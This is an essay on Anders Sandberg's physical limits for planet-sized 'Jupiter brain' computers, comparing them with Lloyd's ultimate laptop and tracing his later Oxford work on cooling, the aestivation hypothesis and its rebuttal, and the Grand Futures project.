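Zeus's size also reflects a physical limit. The course notes give 10,000 kilometers as the largest possible size for a diamondoid body, the point where the pressure at the center matches the energy that binds the atoms together. They don't specify whether this is a radius or a diameter, but a calculation for a uniform ball of diamond gives a radius of about 11,000 kilometers, so it must be a radius. Zeus, at 18,000 kilometers wide, is therefore slightly under the limit. A quarter of a century later, Sandberg raised the same problem in an article that StatNano (2024) carried, warning that a planet-scale computer with too much mass in one place "could implode under its own weight".

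Zeus makes its own power and never receives a star's whole output, so it also avoids part of Bradbury's complaint about melting. But it has far less energy to work with than a machine built around a star.

Its layout is the strangest part. All of the processors and memory sit in an outer layer 1.35 kilometers thick, which Sandberg called the cortex, and the interior consists of optical links. The layer's share of the volume is roughly three times its thickness divided by the radius:

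3 × 1.35 / 9,000 = 0.00045, or 0.045%

So more than 99.9% of this computer is wiring, even though its nodes aren't all directly connected to one another. Sandberg assumed a small-world network, in which most links are short and a few long ones, here 1% of the total, let any node reach any other in a handful of hops.

That 1% is enough because the long links are so long. Two random points on the surface of Zeus are on average 12,000 kilometers apart in a straight line. If short links are a meter long and as thick as the long ones, the long-range 1% takes up about 100,000 times as much room as the other 99%. Over that average distance, a single light guide one micrometer wide and high, about as thin as visible light allows, fills 12 cubic centimeters, enough space for 10^22 bits of diamondoid memory.

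The problem also gets worse as the machine grows. Doubling the radius gives eight times the volume, but each long link is twice as long, so there is room for only four times as much computing material with the same number of links per unit. The surface area also grows fourfold, so the cortex stays about as thick as before. The power of a computer wired like this grows with its area rather than its volume, so it is far less than people on the list had estimated by multiplying the output of one kilogram by the mass of Jupiter.

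Zeus has about 2,200 cubic centimeters of interior for each cubic centimeter of cortex. With light guides as thin as the one above, that interior has room for fewer than 200 full-length links to serve up to 10^21 bits. So even if signals were instantaneous, distant parts of Zeus could share only a tiny fraction of their data, and the machine would still have to work in modules.

Sandberg considered the cortex the most "volume-efficient" arrangement and the best for cooling. The cooling advantage makes sense because the processors are the main source of heat and all lie close to the surface. The human brain is arranged similarly, with cell bodies concentrated in a thin outer sheet and long fibers filling much of the space underneath.

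### Star-sized, neutron-matter and exotic designs

The paper also describes a brain that encloses a star. This design provides a whole star's energy but involves long delays. According to Vice, Sandberg thought civilizations would probably use Dyson spheres to power star-sized computers, because computing seems to become more important as a civilization advances. This argument is weaker than the ones about light and heat because it extrapolates from a single civilization, ours, and depends on what the builders want, whereas the physical limits were supposed to hold regardless.

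A brain of neutron matter makes the opposite tradeoff. According to the figures in the course notes, it would store 10^19 times as much per cubic centimeter as diamondoid and switch a billion times faster. But nobody knows how to build a logic gate out of neutrons. Sandberg could point to existing molecules and quantum dots for Zeus, but he had only densities and reaction times for neutron matter.

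He put the least certain possibilities under "exotica". Of these, his discussion of quantum computers has held up best. He called them "qualitatively more powerful than classical computers" and a natural choice for very small components. Laboratories have since built many, though none near the scale the paper considers. He also discussed using black holes as processors, and wormholes, which would shorten the distances inside a computer if they exist.

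The black-hole idea works only if the hole doesn't destroy the information that falls in. Lloyd described making a black hole out of matter that encodes the problem, letting it evaporate, and reading the answer from patterns in its Hawking radiation. A one-kilogram hole would last around 10^-19 seconds and perform about 10^32 operations. These are some of the loopholes Yudkowsky had raised with Sandberg in 1997, but Sandberg kept them apart from the main designs and named the physics each one would need.

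### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd's paper came out four months before Sandberg's and addressed a similar question about a much smaller computer. He asked how much computing one kilogram of matter in a one-liter volume could do at most. If a step takes at least πħ/2E, a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Using E = mc² for the energy of the whole kilogram gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The computer's design doesn't change this limit, since dividing the energy among more gates makes each gate slower by the same factor.

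To use all its memory, about 10^31 bits, Lloyd's laptop would have to turn all its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, which he compared to a thermonuclear explosion. It could tolerate no more than about one error in 10^10 operations. Even then, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun puts out. Its parts would also be far from acting in step. Lloyd divided the time a signal takes to cross the machine by the time a bit takes to flip, and got 10^10. This ratio is nearly the same measure as Sandberg's S, and Lloyd found that it falls below one only when the computer is so compressed that it becomes a black hole.

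Lloyd's limit applies to any matter in any arrangement, and he warned that there was no guarantee of ever reaching it. Sandberg wanted to know what someone could build, so he had to account for wiring, weight and cooling. For the mass of Zeus, Lloyd's formula allows about 6 × 10^75 operations per second. Zeus would perform about 10^60 if its entire cortex were memory at Sandberg's density and every bit flipped every 10^-15 seconds. Most of the gap exists because the energy in the atoms' mass goes unused and nearly all of those atoms are wiring.

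Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter was much closer to Sandberg's. He assumed one bit per atomic nucleus and 10^15 operations per bit per second, which gives about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. The speed per bit is the same as that of Sandberg's molecular devices, and the storage density is about 35 times higher. That difference is small for this subject, which suggests that Sandberg's estimate for diamondoid doesn't depend on a peculiar assumption.

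### Life as software

Sandberg argued that as a civilization pushes its information processing toward the physical limits, it eventually becomes advantageous for individuals to exist as software. A software being would need less of any scarce resource, and its abilities would not be fixed by a body: "As technology advances the being will be extended too."

This claim depends on assumptions beyond physics. It assumes, as uploading does, that a running program can be a person. It also assumes that efficiency decides the outcome, either because resources are tight or because the efficient outcompete everyone else. A civilization that had plenty of room and wanted to keep bodies could do so without violating any law of physics. The claim is more convincing as a description of who would live inside a Jupiter brain than as a prediction of what everyone will become.

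Those inhabitants would have to choose between being large and being fast. Delays within a human brain run up to about 100 milliseconds, and light crosses Zeus in 60 milliseconds, so one mind could spread over the entire planet if it thought at roughly human speed. A mind running a million times faster would have to fit into a small region, and it would experience a wait of about a day and a half for a reply from the far side of Zeus. Sandberg observed in his blog post that a civilization of such fast minds might, as a whole, find the pace of the outside universe convenient, even though its individual members would see the universe as frozen.

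## What Sandberg revised and reused, on his blog and at Oxford

Bradbury's main objection to Jupiter brains was that they would melt. In an undated blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg asked how big a computer could get before its waste heat melted it.

### How big before it melts

Suppose a ball of radius R produces P watts in every cubic meter and cools only by radiating from its surface at temperature T. It makes (4/3)πR³P watts and sheds 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, about 5.67 × 10^-8 in metric units. Setting the two equal gives the largest possible radius:

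R = 3σT⁴/P

Sandberg assumed that any molecular material melts above 3,600 K. The last row is calculated by using the formula in reverse, starting from the size of Zeus, his 1999 design.

| Hardware | Heat per cubic meter | Largest radius at 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 100 million W | 29 cm |
| Brain tissue | 14,300 W | 2 km |
| Quantum dots at full speed | 61,787 W | about 460 m (he rounds to 470) |
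| Anything as big as Zeus | about 3 W | 9,000 km |

These radii are generous, since few machines would work at 3,600 K. At room temperature, the brain-like ball could be only about 10 centimeters in radius, roughly the size of a head.

Zeus keeps its processors in a thin outer layer. Even so, if that layer consisted of quantum dots running at full speed, it would produce about nine times as much heat as the surface could radiate at 3,600 K, and about 180,000 times as much as it could radiate at room temperature. The builders would need enormous radiators or much slower circuits.

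Slowing a computer's circuits can increase its total computing by allowing the machine to be much larger. In a reversible computer, the main energy loss behaves like friction, so an operation done at half the speed wastes half as much energy. The machine also does half as many operations per second, so its power use falls to a quarter. Sandberg slowed his quantum dots to 3% of full speed, which cut the heat by a factor of a thousand and let the radius grow by the same factor, to about 460 kilometers. The larger machine has a billion times the volume, so even at 3% speed it does about 30 million times as much computing.

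It also needs a billion times as much material, though. Dividing that material into a billion small balls running at full speed would give about 30 times more computing still. But the balls would use a thousand times as much power and have to stay far enough apart not to overheat one another.

Sandberg then used Landauer's principle to calculate the maximum number of bits a planet-sized machine could erase. His figures are about 2.3 times too high, apparently because he used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. For a cubic meter using one watt, the correct limits are 2.9 × 10^19 erasures per second at 3,600 K and 3.5 × 10^22 at 3 K.

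The cold figure has a bigger problem. A planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometers at 3 K could radiate only about two trillionths of a watt per cubic meter of its volume, far less than the one watt Sandberg assumed. If each planet produces only as much heat as it can radiate, the hot one can erase more than a billion times as many bits per second, but the cold one can erase 1,200 times as many bits per joule. The hot planet is better if its owner is short of time, and the cold one is better if the owner is short of energy. At Oxford, Sandberg eventually argued for the cold option.

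### Cooling pipes

A large computer could also pump coolant through its interior and spread the heat over radiators bigger than itself. The difficulty is that pipes take up room. If V(R) is the volume of computing material within radius R, and each square meter of pipe cross-section can carry X watts, then

V′(R) = 4πR² − PV(R)/X

Each shell has to give up enough of its area to pipes to carry out all the heat made further in. For a large ball, the volume left over grows as R², so most of the added volume goes to pipes. Sandberg had found in 1999 that long-distance wiring imposes the same kind of limit.

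Sandberg calculated that a ball one kilometer in radius, with quantum dots running at full speed and X at 100,000 watts, would contain 7.7 million cubic meters of computing material, but his own formula gives about 20 million, or 0.5% of the ball. He correctly calculated that the computing material would fill 86% of the ball at 3% speed.

The heat still has to leave at the other end. Even the 0.5% version would need about 2,700 square kilometers of radiator at room temperature, about 200 times the ball's surface area. Sandberg suggested in the comments that a reflector could shade the radiators from sunlight. He left out the energy spent on pumping, which had been part of Bradbury's complaint.

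He concluded that "building a Jupiter-sized computer is tough" and that asteroid-sized ones are far easier. He expected any planet-sized system to use reversible computing or to be mostly passive storage. The 1999 paper had already recommended reversible computing, so the post changes the emphasis more than it reverses his position. The post also leaves out wiring, which took up nearly all of Zeus, so a real machine would face tighter limits than the post describes.

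In a reply to a reader, Sandberg wrote that the term "Jupiter brain" had stuck since "the early 1990s when we were discussing on the Extropians mailing list". This documents the link between the list and his blog, but the link to his academic work is harder to trace.

### The move to Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes Sandberg as one of its earliest hires and, like Bostrom, an Extropian. At his interview, Sandberg explained some neuroscience and showed that he could design websites. He began work at the institute in January 2006, and he and Bostrom lodged in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit.

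Sandberg's Oxford faculty profile has a slightly different chronology, listing him at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics from 2006 to 2007 and at the institute only from 2007. The two accounts are easy to reconcile because the centre and the institute shared offices and jointly ran Oxford's part of ENHANCE, the EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that he worked on.

His early publications reflect that job. On Sandberg's publication list, 10 of the 17 entries for 2006 to 2009 are labeled "enhancement" and cover subjects such as drugs for memory, sleep and love. None is about giant computers. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that staff in those years sometimes had to do less relevant research "just to pay the bills", so the list may show what funders wanted as much as what interested him.

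He returned to uploading quickly. In May 2007 the institute held a two-day workshop on it, which led to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They treated uploading, which had been an entry on Sandberg's web pages in the 1990s, as a research problem. Sandberg then wrote papers on whether emulation was feasible, ethical and safe. The field remained small, but he wrote that by a second workshop in 2023 many of the "blue-sky visions of 2007" had become practical reality.

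*Eternity in six hours* (2013), which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at the institute, returned to the 1997 quarrel over how fast a superintelligence could fill the universe. Yudkowsky had answered "zero time". Armstrong and Sandberg kept to known physics and concluded that a civilization could use the resources of one solar system to send self-copying probes to nearly every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. It could launch the probes quickly, but they would take eons to arrive.

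In 1996 Sandberg argued that growth could keep pace with the cube of time. That argument needed correcting after astronomers found in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates how much matter is still reachable. Probes at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^50 kilograms, most of it dark matter, and probes at 99% of light speed could reach 36 times as much. The reachable region keeps shrinking, so probes launched earlier could reach more.

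### Waiting for a colder universe

If expansion is that easy, older civilizations should have reached us already, a puzzle known as the Fermi question. Sandberg and colleagues suggested that these civilizations may be aestivating (sleeping through a season that is too hot).

The argument starts from Landauer's principle. Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits, for instance to prepare fresh memory, and the minimum energy needed to erase each one is proportional to the temperature at which the computer dumps heat. The coldest heat sink available will eventually be the cosmic background radiation, which is now at about 3 K and cools as the universe expands, so a joule saved for later can erase more bits.

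The cooling will end because the horizon of an accelerating universe gives off faint radiation of its own, at about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. The background will fall to that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Today's temperature is about 10^30 times higher, so the claimed gain from waiting is about 10^30 times more computation from the same energy. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy then, would power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would now.

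No civilization could get the full gain in any reasonable time, because a working computer heats itself. The table shows the results for a civilization that uses the ordinary matter of a galactic supercluster as fuel. The last column compares each case with using all of that fuel today at 3 K, which would allow about 10^85 erasures.

| Working temperature | What sets it | Total erasures | Gain over today |
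|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | Finishing before protons decay, if they last 10^33 years | 10^90 | about 400,000 |
| 10^-8 K | Below this, further cooling hardly reduces errors | 10^93 | about 300 million |
| Near 10^-30 K | The horizon's own radiation | 10^115 | about 10^30 |

The paper prints 10^80 in the first row, but its inputs give 10^90. A total of 10^80 would be worse than not waiting. In the last row, the civilization pauses for 100 quadrillion years after every erased bit. Sandberg and colleagues considered the middle row more realistic, though it would still take more than 10^44 years. A gain of 300 million is still a good reason to wait, but it is far smaller than 10^30.

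This also explains why Sandberg could praise hot computers on his blog and cold ones here. A computer with a fixed surface to cool from can make more erasures per second if it uses more power, but it also runs warmer, so it makes fewer erasures in total from a fixed stock of energy.

To answer the Fermi question, the hypothesis needs several assumptions beyond thermodynamics. Civilizations must have arisen long before ours, spread widely, controlled their own members and held off rivals. Enough of them must also choose to sleep, and their sleep must leave the sky looking natural. The paper tests the last condition by considering what a sleeper would want to protect. It argues that nobody would bother to put out stars, because they turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes. Collisions between galaxies fling out much more mass, but preventing one would take a maneuver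 as bright as 500 trillion Suns for a billion years, which astronomers would have noticed. The paper concludes that any sleepers nearby must not care much about saving dark matter.

### The objection

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied to the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), arguing that a civilization has no reason to wait yet. They had first sent Sandberg their summary of his argument, and he agreed that it was fair. Bennett was a pioneer of reversible computing, and Hanson had announced Sandberg's Jupiter brains paper to the Extropians in 1999.

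Their objection concerns where the entropy goes. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer, and Sandberg and colleagues assumed that it must end up in the background radiation. But it can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as its energy allows. Take a hot object and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and push the disorder into the colder object until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits they can absorb is

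(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is their combined entropy now and S_max is the most they could have. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this formula, so waiting for the sky to cool gains nothing.

The aestivation paper nearly made this point. It noted that a civilization could use an ordered reservoir instead of energy to erase information, but that making one would presumably take work "unless it can be found naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues replied, in effect, that today's universe is full of untapped reservoirs, since stars, planets and gas are all far from equilibrium with one another.

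They agreed that waiting pays once all of that has run down to a single temperature T_R. If the leftover matter has heat capacity C and the sky is at temperature T, the number of bits it can still erase is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

For matter at 300 K, the part in brackets is about 94 with the sky at 3 K and about 10^32 at the final temperature, which restores the 10^30 gain. A civilization that uses each small temperature difference as it appears gets almost nothing after the first round, because the yield shrinks with the square of the difference. Even then, it could delay the wait by sealing some of the background radiation in an insulated box and dumping its entropy there, where it remains recoverable. It would have to sleep only after taking control of all the matter it could reach.

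I find no good answer to this in the original paper. The objection also undermines the argument about stars. A hot star shining into cold space is using up a temperature difference that could be used to erase bits, even if it loses hardly any mass. A civilization that cared about computation should therefore want to harness the stars now, and we would probably see it doing so. Bennett and colleagues did warn that their model treats the background as an endless heat sink, and that a more realistic model might undermine both sides' arguments.

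Sandberg's 2024 report still presents the hypothesis as showing the benefits of an extremely long-term strategy, and doesn't mention the reply. In 2018 he had also published a simpler answer to the Fermi question with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. They found that, given how little anyone knows about the origins of life and intelligence, the universe is quite likely to be nearly empty. If it is, the lack of any sign of other civilizations is not surprising.

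### Did the 1999 paper lead to this?

The abstract that Hanson posted in 1999 lists limits on density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication, and the aestivation paper deals with all five. A message takes 326 million years to cross the paper's supercluster-sized computer, so the computer's speed, like that of Zeus, depends on how well its problems split into parallel pieces.

The 1999 paper is not among the aestivation paper's 41 references. Sandberg and his coauthors wrote that they had based the aestivation paper "very much" on the study of the universe's far future that Freeman Dyson began in 1979, and Dyson had already suggested hibernation as a way to stretch energy. In his 2024 report, Sandberg doesn't mention the Extropians and traces his later research on the limits of civilizations to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper on the value lost by delaying space settlement.

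There is better evidence that the influence came through people. Robert Bradbury, who invented the Matrioshka brain, co-wrote two of the aestivation paper's 41 references, both with Milan Ćirković, who also co-wrote the aestivation paper. One of them proposed looking for alien engineering instead of alien messages, and the aestivation paper adopts this approach, so Bradbury's published work did influence it. The paper also thanks Hanson and Drexler for discussions.

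Sandberg stars the 1999 paper as one of his best. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed it on its website next to a talk he gave in 2001, which looks like someone uploading his older work. He probably drew on what he had learned from writing the paper, since most people remember their own calculations, but he doesn't seem to have said so.

In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that self-improving AI might never far surpass us, partly because intelligence may have fundamental limits. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, replied in 2017 that such limits exist but are probably too far above human ability to matter. Sandberg's numbers support Yampolskiy on this point. Zeus could perform at most about 10^60 bit flips per second, while Moravec put the human brain at 10^14 instructions per second. Walsh also argued that each improvement may be harder to find than the last,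 which does not depend on how high the limit is.

### *Grand Futures*

In the institute's last years Sandberg turned these subjects into a research program called Grand Futures, which tried to work out rigorous limits on what any future intelligence could achieve. Most of the results were to appear in a book of the same name. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, the host introduced the book as "hopefully forthcoming", and Sandberg called it "as yet unpublished" in his 2024 report. It does not appear to have come out since.

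Sandberg still drew on much of his 1990s material in the interview. He described a future in which people become software and live on quantum-dot computers, powered by solar panels covering part of the Sahara. He had calculated that these panels could run all of humanity, a much more modest proposal than converting Jupiter. He had also come to suspect that social limits might be tighter than physical ones, since moving a galaxy would require a project team that lasted a billion years. This led him to study how long civilizations survive. He found that their risk of collapse doesn't seem to rise with age, and recommended keeping backup civilizations in case of bad luck.

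Oxford's Philosophy Faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg is now a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, according to the unNatural Selection podcast episode *Neurotech*. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, lists his 2026 talk "How Fast Can We Build a Dyson Sphere?"
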